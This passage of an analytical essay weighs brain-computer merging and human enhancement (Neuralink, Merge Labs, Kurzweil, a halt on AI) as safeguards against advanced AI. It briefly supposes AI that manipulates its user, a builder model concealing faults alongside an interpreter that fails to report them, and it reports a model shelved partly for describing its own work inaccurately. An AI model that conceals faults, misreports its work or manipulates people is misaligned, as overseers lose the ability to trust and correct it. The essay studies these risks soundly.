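That implant would still be far from a merging interface. Neuralink's reported plan is to go from about 3,000 channels in 2026 to 25,000 in 2028, which means doubling the number roughly every eight months. The LessWrong sequence's proposal needs a few hundred million connections. Growing from 25,000 to 300 million at the same pace would take

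log₂(300,000,000 / 25,000) ≈ 13.6 doublings,

or about nine more years, so Neuralink would get there in 2037. This assumes that the company keeps up a pace it has so far only planned, and it leaves out trials and the problem of writing ideas.

Musk has often been too optimistic about dates, and AI may take longer than he expects. But for his plan to work, AI would have to take about ten years longer while Neuralink stayed on schedule. Otherwise, people would have to control AI smarter than any human for ten years without merging. They would then have some other safeguard, and Musk would need to explain why it will stop working.

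#### A partner that can persuade

Musk's plan also needs a trustworthy partner AI, yet he has doubted how well people would fare against a very capable one. The News International's *Elon Musk says superintelligent AI could ‘one-shot’ humans* quotes a post in which he predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would overcome many people, possibly including him. He was talking about persuasion in general, which doesn't require an implant, but a person who can't resist an AI's arguments on a screen is unlikely to do better when its suggestions feel like their own thoughts.

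Musk could reply that a merged AI would not want to manipulate its partner. This is the claim he most needs to support, and Neuralink could begin testing a small part of it now, because it has already let a participant start Grok through the implant. The company could give participants the same tasks at different connection speeds and count how often they notice and correct an agent that departs from their wishes. Better results at higher speeds would be some evidence that bandwidth gives people control, but they wouldn't show that the agent shared anyone's aims, which Musk's comparison with the limbic system requires.

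### Merge Labs: one developer at both ends

Merge Labs launched publicly on 15 January 2026. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) puts its first funding round at $252 million, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) mentions a report of $250 million. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* says that OpenAI led the round but did not disclose how much it invested. Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell also invested. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity.

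OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". It presents the interface as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and does not claim that the interface would protect people from AI. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself", because it would make the technology meaningful to people and widen their experience. This reason addresses the fear of becoming irrelevant more than the fear of losing control.

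The circularity objection is only about safeguards, so a company that sells a better way to use AI can accept it fully. The objection matters if people also expect Merge Labs to deliver what Altman wrote about in 2017, which was putting humans and machines on a single team to prevent conflict between them.

#### How the device would work

Merge Labs wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. Today's electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and detect only the neurons near them, while ultrasound can penetrate many centimetres and cover almost the whole brain. Ultrasound's resolution is about a hundred microns, which is too coarse to separate one neuron from its neighbours. The company therefore hopes to give neurons proteins that make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder whose laboratory at Caltech developed much of the underlying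 technology, told Core Memory that ultrasound could also change what neurons do, which would provide write access.

The company hasn't said how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory presumes that it would use gene therapy, but points out that no existing therapy could spread widely enough and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Gene therapy would also complicate testing, because users might not be able to remove the proteins the way they could take off an ultrasound device. The company would therefore need good evidence about the proteins' long-term effects before giving them to healthy people.

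#### The AI that builds and the AI that interprets

OpenAI expects AI to accelerate the bioengineering, the neuroscience and the design of the device, and plans to work with Merge Labs on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools". This expectation is weaker than the dependency premise, because AI can speed up work that people could finish without it. In its launch post, quoted by Observer, Merge Labs said it thinks "in decades rather than years". Over several decades, people might not need advanced AI to build the device, but anyone who wants it within ten years probably does.

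OpenAI also expects the interface to benefit from "AI operating systems" that interpret what the user intends, adapt to each person and work reliably with limited and noisy signals. Such software has more power than it may seem to, because it has to guess more when the signal is noisier.

Suppose that a user wants to refuse a proposal, but the software has learned that this user accepts 90% of such proposals. The brain signal favours "no" by three to one. Combining the two by Bayes' rule, the software puts the probability of "yes" at

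0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 75%,

and reports that the user agreed. The software is working correctly and has no bad motive, yet the user has lost a decision. If the signal favoured "no" by thirty to one, the probability of "yes" would fall to 23% and the refusal would get through. More usable bandwidth would therefore protect this user, as Musk and Altman hope. The interface could also ask for confirmation before doing anything important, which would cost a little time.

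OpenAI doesn't say who will supply the operating system. If OpenAI's models do both jobs, they will help design the interface and also interpret everything it reports to the user. The danger is that the builder and the interpreter could fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the builder conceals a fault and a 5% chance that the interpreter fails to report it. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the builder and interpreter are versions of one model and always fail together, the chance is 5%, twenty times as high. For real models from one developer, it would be somewhere in between.

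The trust premise therefore applies especially strongly to Merge Labs. OpenAI's recent record adds to the concern, since the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model described its own work inaccurately. Merge Labs could weaken the premise considerably by letting outside laboratories rebuild and test the device and letting users run it with another developer's software.

The device would probably also arrive too late to serve as a safeguard. Blania has been considering that AGI might arrive very soon, but he says the interface will "probably take many years". Medical trials will come first, and Shapiro says the ultimate goal is for as many people as possible to use it. A safe AI builder from OpenAI would not remove the danger from other developers' systems, so the redundancy premise may not hold here. But if merging is meant to deal with those systems, Merge Labs has to explain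 what protects people from them during the decades of development.

### Kurzweil: human-level AI first

Ray Kurzweil reverses Musk's order of steps. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps to his long-standing prediction that AI will reach human level by 2029. During the 2030s, he expects microscopic robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, to computers in the cloud. By 2045, his date for the singularity, he expects this combination to have expanded human intelligence about a millionfold.

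This is a forecast more than a safety plan. Kurzweil wants the link mainly for what it would add to human life, and he could agree that people must make AI safe by other means. The objection is still worth applying to his sequence because people often cite him to support the idea that humans will avoid being overtaken if they join the machines.

With these dates, he comes close to assuming the dependency premise. Nobody has built a robot that can travel through the capillaries, settle beside neurons and exchange signals with them. His schedule gives engineers at most about ten years after human-level AI to produce one. They might manage it without that AI, but his schedule is much easier to believe if they use it.

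The trust premise would then apply to billions of tiny machines spread through a person's brain. Engineers could test samples and try them in animals, but finding and removing a faulty robot would be harder than switching off an implant. The cloud system would need even more trust because it would supply most of the thinking. If the biological brain stays as it is, it will account for only about a millionth of the total thinking by 2045.

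The redundancy premise raises a problem because of the order of his dates. If the link arrives in 2035, people without links will have lived for six years with human-level AI, which will presumably have kept improving. If they haven't lost control by then, an advocate has to explain, as Musk does, what kept them safe and why it will stop working.

One possible answer is that people might be able to control AI at roughly human level, though not the far more capable systems of the 2040s, and might merge before those systems arrive. Kurzweil's figures also avoid one weakness of a fixed enhancement, because the extension keeps growing. It grows a millionfold between 2035 and 2045, which is about 20 doublings, or one every six months. But the part that grows is AI, so people would be relying on one rapidly improving AI to protect them from others, and the biological brain would contribute little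 to the defence.

So on Kurzweil's dates, merging can protect only against AI that arrives after the link, and only if developers have already solved alignment well enough to make the link trustworthy. It is uncertain whether merging would add any protection at that stage.

### Enhancing humans while AI waits

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and they suggest that people could become more intelligent before anyone resumes it. This is enhancement in Long's sense and involves no merging with an AI. They don't commit to brain interfaces, and their supplement on making humans smarter mentions AI focused on biotechnology, which suggests biological methods more than electrodes. Any safe method would be enough for their argument if it produced researchers who are much better at recognising a mistaken solution to alignment.

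The 2026 LessWrong sequence is entirely about interfaces. It covers how a computer outside the skull could improve the thinking of existing adults, rather than how to grow new researchers through genetics. Its goal is people who are three to six standard deviations beyond the ablest humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for preventing catastrophe. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, that would be 45 to 90 points above the ablest people alive, if the scale meant anything that high. The author guesses that the ability to learn new skills will be the easiest to boost.

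#### With the halt in place

The dependency premise is weakest in the version with a halt, because human engineers and biologists would have time to do the work with narrow models and would not need an AI capable enough to be dangerous. The trust premise reduces to the ordinary problem of testing a medical treatment. The redundancy premise fails because an AI that is safe for designing genes or electrodes does nothing to make a future superintelligence safe. The lateness premise also fails while the halt lasts.

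The plan has a different weakness, which is that it depends entirely on the halt. Genetic methods that act on embryos are slow. If a method were ready in five years and the children began research at 25, they would contribute nothing for 30 years. Gene therapy for adults could be quicker, but Shulman's doubts about large gains in adults apply to it.

Suppose that each year there is a small and constant chance h that some country or company breaks the agreement and builds a dangerous AI. The chance that the halt lasts n years is

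P = (1 − h)ⁿ.

If h is 2%, a halt has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years and about a 55% chance of lasting 30. These rates are invented, but they show why Yudkowsky and Soares might want narrow AI to speed up the biology. Using narrow AI brings back a mild form of the dependency premise, since governments would have to permit AI that is useful for medicine and forbid AI that could do dangerous research. Their institute, MIRI, has published a draft treaty among the online resources for their book. Any such treaty would need a definition that inspectors could apply to a model trained on biology and that would remain workable as training methods changed.

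A sceptic might also say that a successful halt makes enhancement unnecessary, because the halt already protects people from AI. This resembles the redundancy premise, with the halt in place of the safe builder. The objection is correct while the halt lasts, but enhancement would give people a way to end the halt safely, and would be most useful if they couldn't maintain it forever.

#### When the halt comes second

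The LessWrong sequence puts enhancement before a halt. Its author hopes that someone with superhuman powers of persuasion could negotiate the halt, which would provide the extra time, and that a mathematician or philosopher enhanced in other ways could work out how to make an AI accept correction.

This creates a separate, practical circle, because people need the interface to win the time they need to develop it. They can break the circle only if the first useful device arrives while AI companies are still advancing at full speed, so no halt would relax the timing condition. The author estimates that hardware like Merge Labs' will take at least ten years, so the device is unlikely to arrive soon enough if AI becomes dangerous this decade.

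The rest of the objection is weaker here. A server that runs narrow algorithms to improve a person's memory or learning has no plans of its own, and the author sees not having to align a superintelligence as one of the plan's main attractions. The plan would lose this advantage if the algorithms grew into a general AI that did much of the thinking. The plan also needs only a few users, who could agree to careful monitoring.

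The author assumes that such a person is aligned, but Carlsmith would not accept that assumption about human motives without safeguards. Someone persuasive enough to talk governments into stopping AI could also talk them into other things. An advocate would have to explain who chooses the first users and how less intelligent people could tell whether those users' advice was honest.

### Which plans the objection reaches

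The objection applies most strongly to Kurzweil's sequence, if someone offers it as a safeguard, because the sequence puts human-level AI first. It applies next most strongly to Merge Labs' proposal, again if that is offered as a safeguard. Musk's plan could avoid the circularity, but its dates are inconsistent. The objection barely applies to enhancement under a halt, whose success depends on the halt.

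The lateness column covers danger from any AI, because a device that people build without AI's help can still arrive too late. "Open" means that the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Proposal | Dependency | Trust | Redundancy | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, as Musk presents it | Open: people build today's implant, but nobody can yet write ideas | Weak for the builder, since people design the device; strong for the partner | Fails: no AI builder to make merging unnecessary, and rival AIs remain | Holds on Musk's dates: smarter AI in 2027, first healthy user by 2030 |
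| Merge Labs, if meant as a safeguard | Holds for a device within ten years; open over several decades | Holds: one developer may supply both builder and interpreter | Open: other developers' AI remains a danger | Probably holds: the founders expect AGI before the device |
| Kurzweil's sequence, if meant as a safeguard | Probably holds: only about ten years to invent brain robots | Holds: robots hard to remove, and the cloud does most of the thinking | Mostly holds: something else has already kept people safe for years | Holds if the AI of 2029 is unsafe |
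| Enhancement during a halt (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Fails: decades of time and narrow models | Mostly fails: ordinary medical testing | Fails: a safe biology AI leaves superintelligence unsolved | Fails while the halt lasts |
| Enhancement to win a halt (LessWrong sequence) | Open: possible without advanced AI, but perhaps not soon | Weak while the algorithms stay narrow | Fails: later AI remains a danger | Probably holds: at least ten years, with AI still advancing |
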